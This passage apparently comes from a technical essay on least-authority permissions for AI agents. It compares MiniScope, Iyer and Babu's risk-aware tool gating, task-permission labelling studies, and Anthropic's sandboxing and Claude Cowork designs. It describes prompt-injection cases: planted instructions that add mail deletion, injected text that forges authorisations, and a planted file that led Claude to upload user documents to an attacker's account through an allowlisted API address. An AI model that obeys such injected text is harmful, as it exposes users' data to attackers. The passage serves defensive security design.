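MiniScope reduces the number of prompts but doesn't eliminate them. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it prompted for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. That is 90 to 300 prompts per 500 requests. MiniScope also takes the agent's plan as given. If a planted instruction has added a step that deletes mail, MiniScope computes the least authority the plan needs, including permission to delete mail, and the user has to notice the deletion.

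Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, hide dangerous tools until the agent needs them. Their method, risk-aware causal gating, gives each tool a contract that lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk, and any authorisations it needs. An email tool might require a draft and the authorisation "recipient confirmed". A risky tool becomes visible only if it lies on the best path to the goal and

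required facts ∪ authorisations ⊆ facts established so far.

To find the best path, the method adds up a score and takes the lowest:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk.

A low-risk tool, such as a search, adds 0 to the risk. A reversible change adds 1, and an irreversible or outwardly visible action, such as sending mail, adds 4. With the default λ of 2, one such action counts as much as nine low-risk steps, so the agent avoids it whenever a low-risk route is fewer than eight steps longer.

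On Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, this stopped risky tools from ever appearing without authorisation and injections from ever triggering high-risk calls, while agents still completed tasks that needed those tools. Tests with seven hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro, showed the same pattern. The protection failed when injected text could forge an authorisation, so only trusted steps, such as a confirmation from the user, may set one.

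In one of Iyer and Babu's examples, reading an email is enough to confirm a recipient, because the system takes the address from the message's verified details. An attacker who sends the email from a real account would then seem to pass this check. Iyer and Babu state that the method does not prevent misuse of an authorised tool, or harm from combining tools that are individually safe.

Both methods need an accurate description of every tool. Zhu and colleagues maintain a table that links each MCP function to the operations it performs, and two people labelled the risks in Iyer and Babu's benchmark by hand. A tool that the agent has just written has no such description. As with AGENTCAP and PACE, the host can instead rely on the descriptions of the objects the tool holds.

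### Knowing what a task needs

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, raise a more basic objection. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and others can check the list against the code, but an agent has only a request in ordinary language, which can change at any moment. In their example, "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", the agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, it needs different permissions. Software could clear the agent's memory before working out the new permissions, but the agent would lose useful context. If the software keeps the memory, text from a stranger may influence the new permissions.

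The objection holds for agents that take open-ended requests. An agent summarising issue 745 may find that the issue depends on another one and have good reason to read that too, but nobody could have named the second issue in a rule written beforehand.

The case against least authority is much weaker for the tools that agents write than for the agents themselves. Like a phone app, a registered tool has fixed code and a stated purpose. A weekly summary tool, for example, needs one folder and one address every week, whatever else the user asks the agent to do. If its first grant of permissions is too narrow, the tool fails and the error shows what is missing. The agent's plans may change every minute, but a change to the tool produces a new version that a host can check.

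People may also be able to agree roughly on what ordinary tasks need. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan produced 600 artificial office tasks and labelled each with the fewest permissions it needed from a list of 15. A person reviewed a sample of 60, and agreement was almost perfect (a kappa of 0.967, where 1 is complete agreement), though this was after disagreements had been settled. In the first version, 46 tasks needed more permissions than the company's policy allowed for the role. Revising the tasks and the policy together reduced that to 3. Noyan did not test whether software could predict the labels, and the 15 permissions are much broader than one that names a single comment box.

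A grant can also be useful without being minimal. A tool that needs one folder but can read three still cannot read the other two hundred. Least authority is better understood as a matter of degree.

### Compared with configuring a container

A developer configures a container once for all the tools inside, which appears to save work. But Anthropic describes sandboxing as high-maintenance because each new thing an agent needs to do requires another setting, and anything that needs the network or the host breaks the isolation. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduces a lighter sandbox that uses the operating system to restrict shell commands, so there is no container to manage. The user specifies which folders and network hosts those commands can access. The sandbox covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, file tools, MCP servers and hooks (scripts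 that run automatically at set moments) still run directly on the host.

Stronger isolation caused its own problems in Claude Cowork. At first the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so any startup failure made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, because they broke when the virtual machine updated and some had to communicate with programs on the host. Companies' security software could not inspect the virtual machine, so administrators had to rely on exported logs. Cowork and the WebAssembly-based IronClaw thus both ran MCP servers unconfined for compatibility.

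Container settings can also require as much thought as a grant. Cowork's list of allowed network addresses had to include `api.anthropic.com` so that the product could reach its model. An outside researcher showed that a planted file containing an attacker's key could make Claude upload the user's documents through that address to the attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic concluded that an entry on such a list is a capability grant covering every function at that address. It fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only the machine's own session token, a restriction it had to write specifically for one service, much as a developer writes a wrapper.

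Whether a shared container or separate grants take less work depends on how much the tools differ. If twenty tools all tidy files in one project and none needs a credential or the network, putting that project in one container takes far less work than setting up twenty grants and gives up little protection. Once one of the tools needs to send mail, the developer has to either give all twenty access to the mail service or build a second container for that tool. With separate grants, the developer can write a mail wrapper in perhaps fifty lines, and later tools can reuse it. For an agent that adds tools every week, the work of writing wrappers comes mostly at the start, but someone still has to decide which wrappers each new tool receives.
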